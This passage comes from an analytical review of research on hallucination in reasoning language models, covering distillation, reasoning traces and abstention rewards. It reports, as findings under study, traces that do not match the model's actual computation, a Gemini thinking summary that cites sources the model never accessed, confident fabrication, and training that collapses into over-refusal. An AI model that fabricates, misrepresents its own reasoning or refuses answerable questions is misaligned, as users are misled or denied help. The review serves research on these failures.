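Yao and colleagues describe two recurring faults in the traces of wrong answers. In what they call flaw repetition, the model repeats the same mistaken idea in different words. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from what the trace concluded. They had Qwen3-32B judge whether each fault was present in the wrong responses of three reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of wrong responses that contained each fault.

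| Model | Training | SimpleQA: repetition | SimpleQA: mismatch | TriviaQA: repetition | TriviaQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Distilled Qwen model | Distillation | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the two faults are important causes of hallucination in the models that did not go through both training stages. But even in DeepMath-Zero, the judge found these faults in at most 22% of the traces that led to wrong answers on SimpleQA, and in GLM-4-Z1-32B in less than 7%. The comparison again uses only one model for each training route, and it is unclear which distilled model they used, because the paper's text names the 32B version and its table names the 7B version.

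Repetition often prevents a model from answering. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero made up a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", repeated variations of it until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer. The fabrication is in the trace, so a user who sees only final answers would miss it.

Yao and colleagues' example of a mismatch concerns the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. In its trace, the distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard but wrote that it was not entirely confident. Its final answer named Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the model replaced one wrong name with another. The example is still useful because the doubt expressed in the trace did not appear in the answer.

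### Hesitation before a wrong answer

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, counted such expressions of doubt in DeepSeek-R1's traces. They used questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that specify how internet protocols work, because a reader can check every claim against the text. R1 itself wrote the questions and answered each one five times, and people and models together checked the answers. They compared three sets of questions:

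- Fixed-form questions about a document's details, such as the publication date of an RFC with a given number. Lu and colleagues kept 439 of 702, those on which at least four of the five answers were wrong and the answers were consistent with each other.
- Open "why" questions based on correct facts. They kept the 500 of 540 that R1 answered correctly and consistently all five times.
- "Why" questions containing three false facts. They kept the 484 of 863 on which at least four answers failed to correct all three.

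The table gives averages per trace.

| | "Why" questions, correct answers | Fixed-form questions, wrong answers | False facts in the question, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Returns to an earlier step | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Hesitations such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |

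R1 used 2.2 times as many words of hedging or hesitation before its wrong answers to the fixed-form questions as before its correct ones. (The paper reports this as 220% more, but it is 120% more.) Part of the difference comes from longer reasoning before the wrong answers. Per thousand tokens, R1 used about 26 such words before the wrong answers and 16 before the correct ones.

The kind of question probably explains some of the rest. A model is likely to try several years when asked for the date of a numbered document, and to give an explanation when asked why a protocol works a certain way. The questions with false facts make a fairer comparison because, like the correct set, they are "why" questions based on the same 50 documents. On these questions, R1 used about a third more hedging words per thousand tokens than before correct answers, and its hesitations were only about 9% more frequent.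 The false statements in the questions could account for these differences by themselves.

Lu and colleagues conclude that returning to an earlier claim tends to strengthen it, even without new support. They express this in a formula for how the model's confidence changes between a claim's first appearance and its return:

$$\Delta\text{conf}=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f$ is the influence of the preceding reasoning, $g$ increases as the claim matches the user's prompt more closely, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The formula would explain why R1 goes along with a false premise, but Lu and colleagues did not estimate any of its terms. They acknowledge that they inferred R1's confidence from reading traces rather than measuring it.

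One result from Lu and colleagues counts against the idea that longer reflection entrenches errors. On 92 of the 863 questions with false facts, R1 corrected all three errors in all five answers. Its traces for these questions averaged 1,254 tokens, slightly more than the 1,173 for questions on which it mostly failed. Lu and colleagues treat the 92 questions (10.7%) as evidence that R1 seldom challenges a false prompt, but their test is very strict. A model that handled each false fact properly nine times in ten, independently of the others, would pass it on only about 21% of questions (0.9 to the power of 15).

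Majority voting reduces fabrication if invented answers differ from one attempt to the next, but on 63% of the fixed-form questions R1 was wrong in a consistent way. Comparing answers still helped somewhat. Lu and colleagues tested seven ways of detecting hallucinations, and the best was semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It classified 79% of cases correctly, though it could take two hours on a single input of about a thousand tokens.

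They also edited R1's traces at one of three points and let the model continue. In traces leading to wrong answers, R1 accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of them turned the wrong answer into a right one. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. A typical trace contained nearly seven false claims, so correcting one would often leave others for R1 to build on. R1 might also have corrected a few of the 22.5% on another attempt without an edit, because a question could enter the set with one correct answer out of five.

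### Whether the text reflects the computation

An edit that the model accepts without changing its answer also raises a more basic doubt about whether the written reasoning determines the answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning models can omit steps needed to reach an answer, or include steps that do not correspond to how they reached it. Their own filler experiment supports this. Meaningless text produced most of the gain in accuracy on a single attempt, so some of the useful computation does not appear in the text. The Mylopoulos trace might record how the model arrived at 2005, or it might be a plausible story about a choice the model made in some other way.

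A reasoning trace affects the answer by becoming part of the model's input, whether or not it describes the model's computation. In factual priming, for example, facts taken from a trace helped even when the model received them with thinking switched off. Invented facts could do harm in the same way. But a phrase like "I recall reading that" is weak evidence that anything resembling recall happened in the model, and the same words could precede a correct answer.

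Outsiders can't read the reasoning traces of most commercial models. Google shows users a summary of Gemini's thinking, and Zhao and colleagues had only these summaries when they examined why Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong figure for the Florida bail bond. The summary describes CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all agreeing on two million dollars, although the model had no access to any of them. We can't tell whether Gemini invented this agreement while thinking or the summary introduced it. Much of the evidence in this section comes from gpt-oss-20b and R1, partly because they are open models whose full traces anyone can generate.

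The researchers also chose the published traces as illustrations, so the traces show that a model can reason its way to a fabrication but not how often this happens. The figures on answer positions and false facts come from larger samples, but no study has taken a random sample of fabricated answers and had people classify how each trace arrived at its answer.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

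If the text is an unreliable guide, the model's internal activations might show more directly whether it recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of input. Some features responded when the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film, and others when it did not.

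The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. This could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features therefore helped cause the refusals and were not just correlated with them. The researchers used public autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on a base model, yet the features also affected refusals in the version trained for conversation. Pretraining had apparently already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which the later training used.

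In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features lead the model to decline by default, and others, active for familiar names, suppress them. The model answers when asked about Michael Jordan's sport because his name activates the suppressing features. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

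This failure would explain why models in *HalluHard* guessed more about obscure real works than about invented ones. It also suggests how a long trace could increase fabrication. If familiarity depends on the text so far as well as on the question, inventing details about a person in the trace might make the name seem more familiar and the model less likely to decline. Neither study tested this, because both examined models that answer without a long reasoning trace. A direct test would track the features through a reasoning model's trace and check whether the signal for an unfamiliar name weakens as invented details accumulate.

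The evidence on internal signals in reasoning models is less direct. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a probe on the activations of distilled R1 and Qwen3 models could distinguish solvable mathematics problems from unsolvable ones, but detecting a missing premise is different from detecting an unfamiliar name. Lu and colleagues found that detectors based on token probabilities or attention patterns did little better than chance at separating R1's wrong answers from its right ones. Those detectors measure general uncertainty, so they could miss a signal specific to familiarity, if one exists.

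Yao and colleagues used a probe to test whether a badly calibrated reasoning model has lost the information about which answers are reliable or fails to express it. The accuracies they printed probably come from another table, and they could not settle this even at face value. The printed accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5% on a yes-or-no prediction, so reversing every prediction would give 84.5%. A probe that predicted "correct" for every question would also have an accuracy equal to the model's own score, whatever the activations contained.

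Their calibration results are sounder, although they measure only agreement between ten sampled answers, not anything inside the model. Besides the models trained by reinforcement learning, they tested two that they class as distilled. Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.183, 0.073 higher than its base model, while a distilled Qwen2.5 model of the same size had an error of 0.127, only 0.015 higher than its base model. Giving the same wrong answer in most attempts, as R1 did with the RFC dates, adds to this error. Repeated sampling would then make a fabricated date look like something the model knows.

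## Distillation into small reasoning models

Distilled models showed the largest drop in abstention on AbstentionBench and on problems with a missing premise. Developers like distillation because it needs far less computation than reinforcement learning. If it also makes models fabricate more, the most likely reason is that the student (the model in training) learns to imitate how its teacher (the stronger model) recalls information and reaches an answer, but does not gain the knowledge that made the teacher's answers right.

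### How a student learns from traces

Distillation adjusts the student's weights so that it predicts each token of the teacher's traces and answers from the tokens before it. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it reduces the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_S(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote.

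Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The composer was born in 1871". A student model that has learned the date might give "1871" a probability of 0.9, which adds only 0.1 to the loss. One that hasn't might spread its probability evenly over a hundred years, which adds 4.6. Training raises the probability of "1871" after that composer's name, but this date may never come up again. Thousands of other traces also state a birth year without hedging, so the student is trained far more to state a year than to give the correct one for this composer.

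The student also learns from the teacher when to answer. Suppose a teacher knows 60 of 100 facts and abstains on the rest, while the student knows only 20 of those 60. If the student learns to answer the kinds of question its teacher answered, it will answer 60 questions and get 40 of them wrong, even though the teacher made no errors. To avoid errors, the student would have to abstain on 80 questions, and the teacher's text doesn't indicate which 80.

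DeepSeek's distilled models started from different kinds of model, which affects nearly every comparison below. The 14B and 32B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model started from base models without conversational tuning. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Only the 70B Llama model started from an instruction-tuned model.

### Accuracy before and after distillation

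Yao and colleagues compared five distilled models with the models they came from. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column is the unweighted average of the two tests.

| Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 35.2 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | 34.7 → 31.9 |
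| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | 34.2 → 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | 36.9 → 35.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | 48.0 → 46.0 |

All five averages fell, but the pattern differed between TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Among the four models distilled from R1, the loss on TriviaQA was smaller for each larger model. The 8B model lost 16 points, while the 70B model gained slightly. On SimpleQA, which covers more obscure facts, the 70B model lost five points, more than any other model. But it had more rare facts to lose, and it kept 77% of its correct answers there, compared with 54% for the 8B model.

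Most of the comparisons are with base models, which continue a text and have not learned to hold a conversation. After the three worked examples in the prompt, a base model will probably answer the next question whether or not it knows the answer. The table therefore can't show whether distillation makes a model less willing to abstain. Like the study's other results, it also gives only accuracy.

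Yao and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone teaches a model a shallow reasoning format, in which it writes text that looks like a search of its memory but does not use that text to retry and reflect. Their measurements of weight changes are again evidence against the rival explanation, that training overwrites facts, because the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B changed less than a third as much as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which gained accuracy. But they did not measure the change in the 8B Llama model, which lost a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA, so overwriting could still explain the largest loss in the table.

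### Refusing less than instruction-tuned models

Li and Ng compared four distilled R1 models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size: the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8B version of Llama 3.1. They report higher hallucination rates after distillation on all three benchmarks. The distilled models never went through the reinforcement learning to which Li and Ng attribute hallucination, so that explanation can apply to them only if training on R1's traces transfers its tendency to hallucinate.

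Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested the same four distilled models on news questions from August to December 2025, after the training data of every model in the study had ended. A model asked about a later event is in much the same position as one asked about an unknown entity. The researchers compared four groups of models and counted explicit refusals:

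| Group | Models | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Five Qwen and Llama models | 24.5% |
| Distilled | Four R1-Distill models | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR-1.5B and two 4B Qwen3 models | 16.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on traces | Three small versions of s1.1 | 77.4% |

The distilled models refused a third as often as the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models answered 5.2% of these questions correctly, so if the distilled models did about as well, they gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten.

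But the distilled models did not start from the instruction-tuned models they are compared with. Models learn to abstain partly through conversational tuning. In the Tülu models, the preference stage alone raised abstention by ten points. A base model trained directly on R1's traces missed that tuning, so it may refuse less because it never learned to, rather than because the traces made it more likely to answer. The same objection applies to Li and Ng's four pairs.

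The group labels are also misleading. The s1.1 models learned from a thousand traces that R1 generated, so they are distilled models too. DeepScaleR's developers used reinforcement learning, but they started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two groups trained to imitate R1 have the lowest and the highest refusal rates, so training method alone can't explain the difference.

The s1.1 models also refused 73.6% of questions from 2023, which were within their training data, and got almost none right in either period, so their high refusal rate does not reflect good judgement about what they know. Some of these refusals may not be real. In another part of the study, the 1.5B version "refused" every short ethics question when it saw no worked examples and none when it saw five, probably because without examples it failed to produce an answer that the grader could read. The larger s1.1-32B abstained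 much less than its instruction-tuned original on AbstentionBench.

Finally, refusing was not always the right response to the later questions. One of them, dated November 2025, asks which illness could be more severe in the United States that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. A model could sensibly answer "flu" without any news from that autumn. The prompt also told the models to give only the exact answer, which discouraged them from explaining that they lacked the information.

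### A distilled model that abstains after more thinking

Zhao and colleagues appended "Wait" to lengthen the thinking of three distilled R1 models (Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B). Unlike the researchers above, they told the models to answer only when sure. Qwen 7B and Llama 8B showed no consistent trend in accuracy or errors.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did improve with longer reasoning. Its hallucination ratio fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA, as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, and by around eight points on each of the other two benchmarks. Its accuracy showed no consistent gain, and 88.8% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became abstentions. Longer thinking therefore reduced fabrication in this model by making it answer less, the opposite of what happened in gpt-oss-20b.

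A model distilled from R1 will have learned to follow "wait" with a doubt or a check, as R1 does. Appending the word may therefore have prompted the model to reconsider, rather than just giving it more room to think. It is unclear why the same cue did not help the other two distilled models.

Even with its longest reasoning, the 14B model had a higher hallucination ratio than the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, it had answered 5.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 3.9% for the 8B Llama model. A model can answer slightly more questions correctly than another and still fabricate more, because it attempts more questions.

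### Better answers from worse reasoning

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of the traces from the rest of a developer's recipe. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by distilling a model and testing it before and after. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions to questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set based on American medical licensing exams. They fine-tuned the main student, Qwen3-8B, with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

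The distillation was successful by the usual measures. On the 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts per question rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Its calibration also improved, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.096 to 0.034.

The researchers then took one reasoning trace per question, split it into steps, and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence and mark only factual errors. Of the steps it could judge, 30.6% were wrong before distillation and 50.3% were wrong afterwards. Only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps were wrong, so the student was adding its own errors while imitating the teacher's style.

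The researchers repeated the test with other students and with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off. The accuracy figures in the table are comparable within each row but not always between rows, because the researchers used a single attempt instead of a vote for the 32B model. The step errors in the last three rows come from 500 questions.

| Student and teacher | Answer accuracy | Steps judged wrong |
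|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% → 84.4% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, weaker teacher | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |

After distillation, the number of wrong steps per trace in Qwen3-8B rose by about 30%. Longer reasoning can't be the cause, because the traces got shorter, from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0. Wrong answers don't explain the increase either, because the share of wrong steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation.

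The gain in accuracy came mostly from choosing better among answers the student already considered. Distillation corrected the student's majority vote on 159 questions and made a correct vote wrong on 40. On most of the corrected questions, the right option had been the student's second most common choice. The student got better at picking an option but worse at stating true medical facts in its reasoning, which is consistent with it having learned a way of reaching answers rather than the teacher's knowledge.

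The error rates depend heavily on the judge, but the increase appeared with every other judging model and prompt, ranging from 7.7 to 19.8 points. Hiding the correct answer from the judge made little difference. A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the distilled student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. If each model contributed about 50 steps, the difference between the two versions of the student is about one and a half standard errors, so the expert's result agrees with the judges' but adds little evidence for the increase.

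The effect has limits. Distillation made the steps more accurate in Mistral-7B, a weaker model that made many more errors to begin with, apparently because it lacked basic skills that the teacher's examples could supply. The researchers also treat GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions) as marking where the effect stops. They conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves much of the explanation open and the student is good enough to sound like an expert.

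The experiment tests the habit of stating a specific claim without the knowledge to support it, which produces fabrication. It doesn't test whether a model abstains on an unknown entity, because the exam questions are about real conditions and always include a correct option. The steps became less reliable without the usual warning signs. Accuracy and calibration both improved, and the overall frequency of hedging words did not reflect the change.

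### Overconfidence inherited from the teacher

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific cause. They suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a teacher more inclined to guess, and that distillation passes this overconfidence on to the student, which then hallucinates when it is uncertain. They base the claim about the teacher on Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing.

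Their experiments use a kind of distillation in which the student matches the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just the token the teacher wrote. They retrained some teachers to stay close to a small model's way of writing and others to move away from it, while still rewarding both for solving their tasks. The teachers that moved away kept their own accuracy but made their students much less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 29.7% to 12.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question, where guessing gets about 10%.

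Zhan and colleagues formed their hypothesis while reading the failures of these students, which often wrote fluent but false answers to knowledge questions. Because their teacher was deliberately made harmful, these students may reveal little about ordinary distillation. The researchers did not test the hypothesis by comparing teachers with and without reinforcement learning.

One sign they cite is also doubtful, namely a large gap between how often at least one of 16 attempts is right and how often the majority vote is right. On MMLU-Pro, this gap was 42 points for Qwen3-1.7B before distillation and 30 points after distillation from the harmful teacher, so a large gap did not indicate the damage.

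With ordinary teachers, the same method raised some knowledge scores. Qwen3-1.7B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 29.7% to 45.8%, and Gemma-3-4B's rose from 34.4% to 38.9%. Their scores on a test of common sense changed by no more than two points. Some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. These tests have no option to abstain, so the scores don't show whether the students also guessed more.

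Similarity to the teacher can be a poor indicator of whether a student's reasoning trace is correct. For prompts where the student had produced both a correct and an incorrect trace, Zhan and colleagues measured how far each one diverged from the teacher's predictions. On SuperGPQA, a set of hard knowledge questions, the incorrect trace was closer to the 8B Qwen teacher's predictions for 60% of the prompts, and to the 32B teacher's for 66%. A method that pulls the student towards the teacher would therefore often favour the incorrect trace. On difficult mathematics, the figure was below 40% for all three Qwen teachers. However, the measure sums differences over the whole text, so short traces tend to look closer to the teacher whether or not they are correct.

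### Traces that contain checked facts

*Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* gives the best reason to doubt that distillation must make small models less accurate. The small models in that paper learned from reasoning traces enriched with facts from a knowledge graph.

This is compatible with the medical audit. In both studies, small models gave more correct final answers after learning from reasoning traces. Complex questions have several steps, and a model can improve by learning to break them up and combine facts it already has, as GPT-5 did on FRAMES when thinking was on. A student model's answers can improve in this way while it states more false things in its reasoning, and answer accuracy would not reveal those false statements.

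The knowledge graph could also reduce fabrication directly if it replaces facts the teacher recalls unreliably with true ones. But the student still has to predict facts it may never have learned. An enriched trace that correctly gives an obscure person's birth year trains the student to state a year, just as an unenriched trace does. Researchers would have to test the student on invented names, or count its abstentions, to find out whether better traces make it less likely to make up facts it doesn't know or only teach it more facts.

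### Size, missing knowledge or imitated style

Size can't be the whole explanation, because distillation doesn't change a student's number of weights. But size does seem to affect how much distillation harms a model. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell most in the 8B model, and in the medical audit the share of wrong steps rose by 20 points in Qwen3-8B but by only six and eight in the 14B and 32B versions. A larger student knows more of what its teacher knows and has less to make up. Still, size is a poor predictor of which distilled model fabricates more, since the 14B Qwen model had a high hallucination ratio on SimpleQA.

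A student may lack knowledge because it lost facts during fine-tuning or because it never had the facts its teacher relied on. Loss could account for much of the 8B Llama model's drop on TriviaQA. It is a weaker explanation for the medical results, where the original weights stayed fixed and the students chose the right answer more often than before. The facts the student never had matter more there. The weaker teacher, from the student's own model family, increased errors about half as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. This may be because more of what it wrote was within the student's knowledge. Its style may also have been closer to the student's, or it may have had less influence overall, since it also improved the student's accuracy less.

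The best evidence for imitated style comes from AbstentionBench, which avoids the problem of mismatched starting points by comparing both distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they started from. The 70B Llama model abstained far less after distillation but got slightly more of the answerable questions right, so it had not simply lost its facts. Abstention fell even more in s1.1-32B after training on only a thousand traces, which seems far too few to erase much knowledge but enough to teach a habit.

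Style and missing knowledge probably combine to cause fabrication. The habit of always reaching a definite answer does little harm when the student has the knowledge its teacher had, but it leads to fabrication when the student doesn't, which happens more often with smaller students. This would explain why distilled models can score better on reasoning tests and worse on obscure facts, and possibly why the 32B model distilled from R1 gave explanations for so many of the invented terms in PhantomBench.

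Researchers could separate the two causes by testing which facts a student model can recall before training, then distilling one copy on traces that use only those facts and another on the same number of traces that use facts it cannot recall. If both copies then abstained less often when asked about invented names, the cause would be the style of the traces. If only the second copy did, the cause would be practice in making claims that the student could not support.

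## Experiments that change the training reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually lengthens a model's reasoning traces and rewards only correct answers. Comparing a model before and after this training therefore can't show whether the longer reasoning or the reward makes it fabricate. To separate them, several research groups have kept the reasoning and changed the reward. If a model still reasons at length but declines questions it can't answer, long reasoning alone does not cause fabrication.

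### When guessing pays

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), as under the penalised SimpleQA score. This threshold is 50% for *L* = 1 and 75% for *L* = 3. With *L* = 0, as in R1's mathematics training, guessing never earns less than abstaining. More generally, if a correct answer earns *a*, an abstention *b* and a wrong answer *c*, the threshold is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*).

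The threshold doesn't measure how strongly training pushes a model towards guessing, because a method like R1's learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same question. Suppose a model guesses a birthday at random in 16 responses. The chance that at least one is right is about 4%. Otherwise, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With a four-option question, at least one of 16 random guesses is right 99% of the time, and training then favours the lucky guess over any abstention. A model is therefore more likely to learn to guess from questions with few possible answers, and carry the habit over to birthdays, than to learn it from birthday questions.

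Li and Ng prove that when the reward is either 1 or 0, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question receives no signal to change. The same reasoning applies to a model that always replies "I don't know", so the proof explains how a fabricated answer survives training, but not why a model would come to prefer fabricating to abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If 12 of the 16 responses give a wrong birthday and score −1, and the other four abstain and score 0, the average is −0.75. Training then makes abstaining more likely and giving a date less likely, even though no response was right.

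*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding only outcomes discourages a model from declining to answer across everything it trains on. One study directly measured whether this happens during training.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After training, every model refused unanswerable questions less often, and refusal rates ended between 0% and 16% on all three test sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the flawed school problems in UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The reductions of more than 80% reported in the abstract are relative to modest starting rates.

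The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, a set they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter answerable problems, for instance by deleting a condition. On these problems, the model earned a reward of 1 for replying "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table compares models trained without and with these problems. The first three rows give refusal rates and the last two accuracy on solvable mathematics, all in percent.

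| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, school problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM, competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware, factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| AMC 2023 accuracy | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

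The larger models ended with higher refusal rates than they had before any reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on UMWP almost tripled. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly rose until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K and more on the AMC problems, although there are only 40 of those. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

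The mathematics training could not have taught the models new facts about the world, so the fall in fabrication came from abstention. It is less certain that the models learned to recognise their own ignorance, because the reward teaches them to detect flawed questions. The expected reward for answering is the probability of being right, and the expected reward for refusing is the probability that the question is flawed. On a sound question about an obscure person's birthday, refusing therefore earns nothing, however little the model knows.

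SelfAware fits that reading because nobody can answer its questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take the rise in refusals on this set as evidence that the models recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they did not include any answerable factual questions, so a model that refuses 99% of SelfAware may also refuse to name the capital of France. They test for over-refusal only in mathematics, and the accuracy they report there does not separate wrongful refusals from wrong answers.

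### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, rewarded refusal on ordinary factual questions. They trained two reasoning models with 7 billion weights, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview. The second had already been trained by reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing only above 67% confidence.

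The researchers added a reward for the reasoning itself. GPT-4o mini split each trace into single claims and checked each one against a knowledge base. The reward was the share of claims that the knowledge base supported, from 0 to 1. A further reward of 1 or −1 depended on the format. The researchers expected the checks on reasoning to teach the model the limits of its knowledge.

They tested this by removing parts of the reward. The table gives their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as numbers of questions, converted from percentages of the 300 they drew from SimpleQA.

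| Reward during training | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 234 | 61 | 5 |
| Format only | 222 | 72 | 6 |
| Format and checked claims | 242 | 52 | 6 |
| Format and answer, with refusal at +1 | 182 | 112 | 6 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 173 | 122 | 5 |
| All three, with refusal at −1 | 236 | 61 | 3 |

The full method removed 61 wrong answers and added 61 refusals. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after, so the drop in wrong answers did not come from better recall. Almost all of the drop came from the reward for refusing. Checking the claims without that reward produced more wrong answers than before, and adding the checks to the reward removed only nine, a difference that could be due to chance. On a Chinese version of the test, the checks seem to have hurt, since the model gave wrong answers to 58% of the questions with them and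 41% without.

When the training reward penalized refusals as much as wrong answers, refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model learned to guess. Ren and colleagues conclude that penalizing errors can make a model cautious for a while, but only rewarding refusals keeps it cautious. This agrees with the arithmetic, because when both penalties are 1 the threshold is zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model has any chance of being right.

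Their own figures show over-refusal, although they don't present it that way. In a repeat with five sampled responses per question, Skywork's wrong answers on the Chinese test fell from 58% to 28%, but its correct answers also fell by about half, from 7.1% to 3.3%. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions stayed roughly level, which rules out a general collapse into refusal.

That collapse can happen with the simplest three-way reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In *KARL* (2026), most of the groups of responses that affect abstention early in training contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it has found out what it can recall. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward and learning stops, which can leave a model that abstains on everything. *Abstention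 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives similar failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors. Its remedy resembles a method that has the model report its confidence and rewards it for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

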